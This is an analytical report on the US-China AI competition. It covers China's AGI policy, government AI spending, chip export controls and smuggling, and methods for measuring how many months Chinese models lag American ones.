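The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, makes a detailed case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI matters far more to China's leaders than the brief clause suggests. The paper appeared before the Five-Year Plan and relies largely on local and ministerial documents. It argues that the party sees AGI and adoption as parts of one project, so foreigners are wrong to ask which of the two China wants. In this account, adoption brings in money and public support, and frontier research gives China general models that no foreigner can take away.

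Its best evidence is institutional. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city government and two national ministries. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of human beings, which means AGI however the term is translated. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and systems modelled on the brain. The national five-year plan used almost the same phrase three years later. The phrase had presumably gained some support by then, but it had not become more specific.

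The rest of the case depends heavily on the ambiguous term. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate work on "general large models" and models for particular industries. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But a general large model is the kind of system behind any chatbot, and on this reading almost every government with an AI policy is pursuing AGI. The foundation also cites a 2023 national competition in Wuhu for "general artificial intelligence" applications, which drew more than 300 project teams. The teams almost certainly entered applications of general-purpose models rather than AGI.

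The foundation is also inconsistent about when China made AGI a goal. It quotes the Chinese term from the 2017 plan as proof that AGI was a goal from the start, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. To show how the party-state thinks, it cites the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, but statements by an executive trying to please investors are poor evidence of that.

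Parts of the Chinese state want AGI and have paid people to work on it since at least 2020. There is much weaker evidence that China's leaders think AGI is close, or that they would regard coming second as a disaster, which they would have to believe for there to be a race.

### The case that adoption comes first

The Five-Year Plan and the AI Plus opinions aim mostly to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices. According to the newsletter, officials treated AI primarily as frontier research under the previous plan, and the new one shifts the emphasis towards productive use. The state has numerical targets for adoption but none for AGI. Arcesati contrasts this with the United States, where companies are spending billions to pursue superintelligence.

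That contrast comes partly from comparing the Chinese government with American companies. The two governments look more alike. Trump's planners also complained about slow adoption and did not mention AGI, while China's planners mentioned it once, vaguely. Chorzempa found that both governments want to speed up AI, favour open models and describe AI as crucial to strategic competition. The biggest difference he saw was in the role of the state. Washington proposed to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing proposed that the state itself organise chips, computing networks and data. The companies look alike too. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, as his American competitors do.

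China's current emphasis on adopting AI could change. Chinese planners have badly underestimated some technologies before. Jeremy Wallace, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, describes the country's clean-energy plans as "under promise, over deliver". China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021, the first year of the last plan, and 315 gigawatts in 2025. Readers of that plan would not have predicted the increase. If Chinese companies found a cheap way to build much stronger AI, officials would be unlikely to refuse to use it just because the plan only called for exploration.

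### What the Five-Year Plan has on safety

The plan covers AI safety in more detail than its predecessor, which mentioned safety technology only briefly. According to the newsletter, the government wants to strengthen its existing system, in which companies register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and to improve laws and ethical guidelines. It also wants to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That language closely follows what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025.

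The only specific dangers in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Loss of control over an AI system is not among them, although Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned at the annual political meetings that month that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Officials worried more visibly about unemployment, which comes up repeatedly in the plan.

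Trump's planners were more candid in conceding that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. They proposed government research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and other weapons. Both governments treat safety as work to do alongside rapid development. The Chinese safety passages do not prove that Beijing is not racing, because a government trying to develop AI quickly can also want emergency drills.

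### Signs of a crash programme

A crash programme would put speed ahead of cost and most other goals, as the Manhattan Project did. It would probably give a central project authority over researchers and companies, concentrate a large share of the country's best chips in a few places, and keep much of the work secret.

There is no public sign that China has a central AGI project like the Manhattan Project. The Beijing institute is a publicly visible research centre that competes with private companies for talent and attention. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, writes in the DigiChina collection that the state uses subsidies and government purchasing to make Chinese chips and software the cheaper choice, but does not direct companies to build specific models. The new plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods in state-funded projects, according to Ben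 Murphy of Georgetown University.

China's computing power is also scattered. According to Schaefer, many state-owned companies and agencies keep their own machines, which leaves small data centres competing for too few AI chips. She cites data from a state-backed Chinese think tank that put the country's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Planners want a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity. Such a network is good for serving many users but much less suitable for one enormous training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly and fast. The plan also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes. If the government built several of these and reserved them for one developer, that would be the clearest of the three warning signs, though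 building them for paying customers would be a much weaker sign.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and the government has promised to support open-source development. A country hiding its best work would probably do less of this. But Chorzempa points out that nothing in the plan stops companies such as Alibaba from closing their models. They might do so just to earn more money, so a foreign government would have to be careful about treating closed models as evidence that China is hiding its work.

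All this is strong evidence against an open national mobilisation for AGI, but much weaker evidence against a secret one, because a government with a secret programme would publish roughly the same plan as one without. For example, most members of the US Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for.

Secret programmes can leave other signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. In AI, the signs might be well-known Chinese researchers who stop publishing and leave their companies, or a shipment of chips that never turns up in any commercial data centre. American intelligence agencies have orders to look for such signs, and may know more than they have made public.

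## What governments spend on AI and which chips they withhold

Budgets are usually better evidence than plans of what a government wants, because money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another. But AI budgets are hard to interpret, since a headline figure may be taxpayers' money, money from other sources, or money that nobody has yet agreed to provide.

### How to read an AI spending figure

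A US government department first requests money. Congress then appropriates some of it, which legally permits the department to spend it, and the spending may take several years. Journalists often report all three amounts as spending.

A guidance fund, which is common in China, is a state investment fund that uses some public money to attract more from local governments, banks and private investors. Its advertised size usually includes everything the government hopes to raise over the fund's life. Governments also help companies through loans, which they expect to be repaid, and tax breaks for building factories, which cost nothing until somebody builds one. A private pledge announced by a politician is the weakest evidence of state effort. In January 2025, at the White House, Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend $500 billion, none of it federal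 money, on American data centres over four years.

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that over five years, which leaves €50 billion of public money. Spread over the same period, the public money comes to €10 billion a year for the 27 EU countries. Not all of it is new spending, since the Commission planned to take the first part from existing programmes.

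China's biggest new fund is also smaller than its headline figure suggests. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, put the national venture capital guidance fund at $138 billion in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. Chinese officials expect to raise that sum over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. That averages about $7 billion a year, shared among robotics, AI and other advanced industries.

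### What the American and Chinese governments pay for

The main civilian AI programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Trump launched it in November 2025 without a defined budget, according to Scientific American. The Department of Energy soon announced $320 million in funding, largely for projects at national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics reports that $40 million of this goes to a cloud service for sharing models and data, and $30 million to a consortium that aims to build "self-improving" scientific models. These figures are more certain than most in this field because they are awards to particular projects.

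In July 2026 the administration promised much more, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon's contribution shows how slowly such a sum can arrive. It planned to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years, but only about $200 million of that was for fiscal 2026. The other $1.3 billion was for a year that had not yet begun, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.)

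The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States, along with a tax credit for building them. The money is spread over many years, and only part of it counts as AI spending because the factories also make chips for cars, phones and weapons.

The largest American figures are requests for defence spending. FedFM's *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, an unofficial tally, puts AI spending in the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 at $58.5 billion. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reported a request of $29.5 billion for AI computing, which probably overlaps with that total. Some of the requested money depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported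 that one programme relied entirely on such a bill. The programme had received nothing in either of the two previous years.

If Congress granted the full request, AI would take about 4 per cent of the American defence budget, up from an estimated 0.7 per cent in 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same spending. The whole defence budget would grow by 44 per cent in a year, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. That growth would meet Wallace's test for an arms race on the American side, but China's official defence budget has been growing by only about 7 per cent a year.

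China's government spends on AI mainly through investment funds. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, puts the third national chip fund, which opened in May 2024, at $47.5 billion. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, followed in early 2025. The chip fund is one of its investors, so the two figures partly overlap. Both funds buy shares in companies over many years to earn a return.

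Local support is harder to count. Some Chinese cities give small companies vouchers for computing time, and some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. State-owned grid companies build power lines that serve both data centres and other customers. No published budget covers all of this, so any total for Chinese state spending on AI is partly a guess.

The Chinese state also has less money to spare than its long list of funds suggests. In 2025 its general budget revenue fell for the first time in over 30 years outside the pandemic, and its combined deficit reached a record 9 per cent of GDP. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed an American AGI project, published these figures in its *China Bulletin* (2026).

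### Other governments

Smaller powers spend much less, and they too report different kinds of money.

| Country | Date | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2025 | £2 billion over several years | Budget allocation for the national AI plan |
| Japan | November 2024 | More than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Subsidies, investment and loan guarantees, for chips as well as AI |
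| South Korea | August 2025 | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026 | Proposed budget for one year, triple the year before |
| India | March 2024 | ₹103 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Approved programme, much of it for shared computing |

South Korea's figure is the most impressive of these for its size because it covers a single year. Japan's is larger, but much of it supports chip factories, and it includes loan guarantees, which cost the government nothing if the borrowers repay.

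The Gulf states invest through state-owned companies such as MGX in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. MGX also invests in Stargate, so some of the funding for a project announced by an American president comes from another government. Russia relies heavily on Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that trains its own models, so public spending on AI there is hard to separate from the bank's ordinary investment.

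### Who pays for the race

In April, Chan cited plans by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $650 billion in 2026. By the end of October, their forecasts had reached $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). These figures cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but data centres explain most of the growth. Analysts expect the big data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026).

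At the 2026 rate, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day. They spend as much as the Energy Department's $320 million in about four hours, and as much as the White House's $5 billion in two and a half days. The Pentagon's full AI request, if Congress granted it, would equal about a month of their spending.

Companies seem to account for most AI spending in China too. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will spend $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for five American companies. The Chinese figure is many times the yearly average of the national guidance fund, although neither number measures the support Chinese companies receive from state banks and local governments.

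Companies pay for most of this race, but governments still shape it by deciding where companies may build, how soon they get electricity and which foreigners they may sell to. The US government could not easily outspend Microsoft on data centres, yet it can reduce the computing power of every company in China with a single regulation.

### American chip rules since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia had been designing chips to fall just below the first limits, and the new limits covered many of those chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that the new rules also applied to sales to countries in the Middle East and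 to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since 2025. That January, Joe Biden's government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how Trump's officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The Trump administration had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, in April 2025, and it allowed the chip again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the July decision was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

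In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rated the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20. Officials saw the decision as a compromise because they believed sending China no American chips would help Huawei sell its own, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. It also capped an exporter's sales of a chip to China at half its sales of that chip to American users.

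Jordamøn recounts that Chinese customs officers then received orders to block the H200 in January 2026, and that Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it in China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that very few had shipped. The approved total therefore greatly overstates how many chips China has received under the looser policy.

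### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies can also get American computing power by buying smuggled chips, or by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two results are fairly close, but the 90 per cent range for the combined figure runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that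 is detected, which the researchers put at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The number is set to reach 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025 one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's servers. An indictment alleges that the company had already sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummies bearing stickers peeled from the originals.

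Renting remote access to AI chips was mostly legal for Chinese companies until November 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access provided 24 per cent of China's AI compute in 2026 and smuggling 22 per cent. Much of the rented computing power came from Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

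The new rule doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for social media users. An inspector would find it hard to tell from outside whether a large cluster is choosing videos or training a model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* nevertheless predicts that the rule will matter a great deal if officials enforce it. In its model, the rule delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that it stops, so stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months. The delay in the quality of Chinese models could be shorter.

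### China's answer in minerals

China also restricts exports of materials that American manufacturers find hard to replace. In December 2024 it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip restrictions, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in products such as powerful magnets.

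China's control of rare earths comes more from refining than from mining. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths but refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A country with its own ore can therefore still need Chinese refineries.

In October 2025 China announced a much wider rule, covering foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff, but he and Xi agreed to a truce after meeting in South Korea later that month. China suspended the new rule for a year, and Washington suspended its own rule extending its trade blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies. China's pause on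 rare earths now lasts until 10 January 2027, and its pause on the gallium ban until 27 January. China still requires general licences for the minerals and forbids sales to the American military.

So the United States can expect retaliation if it tightens its chip rules. The H20 decision suggests that China has already used its minerals to get some chips, or at least an offer of them. The security dilemma also applies, because American officials describe the controls as keeping AI out of the Chinese military, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

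### Evidence that the controls slow China

The best evidence of the controls' effect comes from Chinese executives. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both statements appear in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Executives can use American rules to excuse late products, but they also have reason to reassure investors, so they would be unlikely to choose to say that the problem may last for years.

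Chinese factories can't soon replace the withheld chips. Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it produces is usable. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei relies on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

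These comparisons show that China is behind in chips, but not how much of the gap is due to the controls, since Chinese chipmakers were also behind before 2022. The effect of the controls is clearest in chipmaking equipment. Because Chinese factories can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, they use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

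### Evidence that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but he thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. He says two shocks made self-sufficiency an urgent goal for Chinese officials: the first Trump administration's decision to cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, and the rules of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent in 2025.

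Forecasts put the Chinese share much higher. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028. TrendForce expects them to have almost that share of the high-end market in 2026, according to *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

Domestic chipmakers' market share is a poor measure of China's self-reliance, however, because it also rises when the supply of foreign chips falls. Suppose Chinese companies buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones. If export controls cut the foreign supply to 10 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the country has 20 chips instead of 100. A higher share could therefore mean that the controls are working.

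Chinese chip output is better evidence, and it is growing. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of chip-printing machine that China can't import, although commercial use is probably years away.

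It is harder to show that the controls caused this effort. China had announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead in all major parts of the chip industry by 2030, so some of the spending would have come anyway. China still chose its own chips after the United States relaxed its rules on the H200, but that does not settle the question. Jordamøn thinks years of changing restrictions had taught Chinese planners never to depend on American supplies. But China's refusal would make equal sense if its leaders had wanted independence all along and welcomed an excuse to force it on their companies.

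During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that the restrictions delayed those countries' access to technology but did not prevent it, and it expects export controls on China to have much the same effect. It also points out that controls can reduce American companies' sales and market share.

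Both sides of this dispute could be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. The shortage is hurting Chinese laboratories now, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. If AI is going to shift the balance of power before then, delaying China by even six months might be worthwhile, even if its chip industry ends up stronger. If the shift takes decades, as it did with steam power, the United States may have given up its leverage over China as a customer for a fairly short head start.

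Frequent reversals make the tradeoff worse for Washington. A threat to cut off supplies gives China a reason to build its own chips even if the United States never carries it out, but only an actual cut-off slows Chinese laboratories. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips alone between their introduction in 2024 and their ban in April 2025, while its government was already paying for replacements.

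## Measurements of how far one country leads

Estimates of the American lead in AI during 2026 ranged from almost nothing to a year and a half. In March the best American model scored only 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese one, and Stanford University's AI Index team concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Research groups that compare when each country reached a given level mostly put China four to nine months behind. In September Trump said the United States was ahead by perhaps a year, or even a year and a half, according to Fakti's *САЩ и Китай влизат в нов етап на битката за ИИ* (in Bulgarian).

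The size of the lead in months matters politically. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but none had a clear answer.

### Why percentages mislead

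Most comparisons start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers combine several benchmarks into an index and compare the best model from each country. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of about 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure in March had been lower. On 27 November the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the 65 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's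 Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Percentage gaps between Chinese and American models can't be compared across different scales, and on many scales a percentage means very little because zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sets one older model at 130 and another at 150, and scores other models relative to them. In April 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 4 per cent lower on this index than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, uses a different scale, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model from that month, scored 37 per cent lower than GPT-5.5.

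CAISI's scale does have a clear meaning, though not as a percentage. The agency treats models as students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The scores are the values that best fit the results, scaled so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

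### How a score becomes a number of months

A lag in months avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, because it depends only on which model scored higher and when. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the follower's best model and note its score and release date.
2. Find the first date on which the leader had released a model with at least that score.
3. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

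Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded that score on 18 November 2025 with 153.45, which puts the lag at five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close in August 2025 with 150.00, as had GPT-5 Pro in October with 150.34 in an earlier edition of the index.

The lag is uncertain because the scores are. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already matched it in August, and the lag grows to more than eight months. If its true score is at the top, the Chinese model was ahead of every model American companies had released until GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later. These extremes probably exaggerate the uncertainty in the lag, since the ranges for the American models extend upwards in much the same way, which suggests that the models share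 most of the error.

A small gap in scores can mean a long lag or a short one, depending on how fast the leader is moving:

lag ≈ gap in scores ÷ leader's progress per month.

On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126.19 to 127.61 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. A country 1.4 points behind at the end of that period was almost 13 months behind. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the best score rose by about a point a month, so the same 1.4 points would have been a lag of about six weeks. A 2.7 per cent gap on this index would have been roughly four points in spring 2026, or about four months. Stanford used a different measure, so this does not convert its figure into months, but "2.7 per cent" and "four months" can describe the same gap.

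The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day the follower releases a model and then grows until the follower releases a better one. If no Chinese company, including Moonshot, had released a new model by 20 June, China's lag would have risen from five months to seven without anything changing in China.

### Estimates of the lag

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Stanford team, by contrast, wrote that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". The findings probably differ because a model can top one ranking while trailing on a broad index. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a widely watched ranking site, but third on Artificial Analysis' index.

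CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading US models in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, roughly equalled GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched a model only four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

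Some of the shortest estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing China with the United States, since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. They also found an average gap of 8 points, which they likened to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure depends a good deal on how one matches models and dates.

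*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a September report in which Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. By late November, Tom's Hardware thought the lag might instead grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. It based this partly on an Epoch AI estimate of six to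 seven months, but that estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber skills.

The lead Trump claimed, a year to a year and a half, is longer than any of these averages. But that range includes Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months and overlaps with the estimate of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said in January that Chinese companies take roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. In June 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks had put the lead at three to six months. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* includes Sheehan's and Sacks's estimates, along with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Huang wants permission to sell chips to China, and the American government might be more willing to allow those sales if it feared losing its lead.

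### What the tests miss

When nearly every model gets nearly every question right, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate the leader from the follower. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include saturated tests and harder ones (all figures are percentages):

| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Mythos Preview (US, limited release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
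| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing known software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On mathematics tests alone, the race looks like a tie. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is widest on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Developers everywhere optimize for public tests. Many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Tests also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure every generation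 of models with one fixed set, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

Changing the tests can also change the measured gap. In data up to 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. By late November, the gap was 18 points. In between, Artificial Analysis had changed the index, and most of it relied on private data for the first time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some of the tests where Chinese models lost ground measure how often a model makes things up. So the gap widened partly because American models improved and partly because the tests changed.

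Testing conditions can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without its developer's prompt. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer might see a smaller gap in cyber skills. CAISI is also part of a government that has an interest in favourable results. When CAISI found in 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model lagged, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results for V4 Pro, which makes it less likely that it selected them to produce a particular result.

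Release dates don't show how long companies had their models before releasing them. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for six months before release, while a Chinese company waits one month. If the lag measured from release dates were six months, the true lag would be 11 months. If both companies waited equally long, the measured lag would be correct. Trump may have had unreleased models in mind, but he would still need evidence about China's unreleased models to support his estimate.

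When a developer trains on a rival's outputs, its lag behind that rival is a poor guide to what would happen if the rival cut off access. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on such extraction. Benchmarks cannot settle the dispute, because scores don't show whether a developer worked out its own methods or copied a rival's outputs.

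### Compute, electricity, researchers and adoption

The American lead looks much larger in hardware than in models. At the end of 2025, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which left at most 29 per cent for China and everyone else. China's share depends on whether one counts the chips its companies own or the ones they use, since they have rented many abroad. Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia. Its next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin does 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the kind of work. Rubin also moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast.

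China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that electricity is of little use for AI without chips. Cheap electricity does let China run less efficient chips.

Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Yet the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Both can be true if the researchers already there stay and few new ones come. American researchers had 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. American developers still produced 50 notable models in 2025, against 30 from China.

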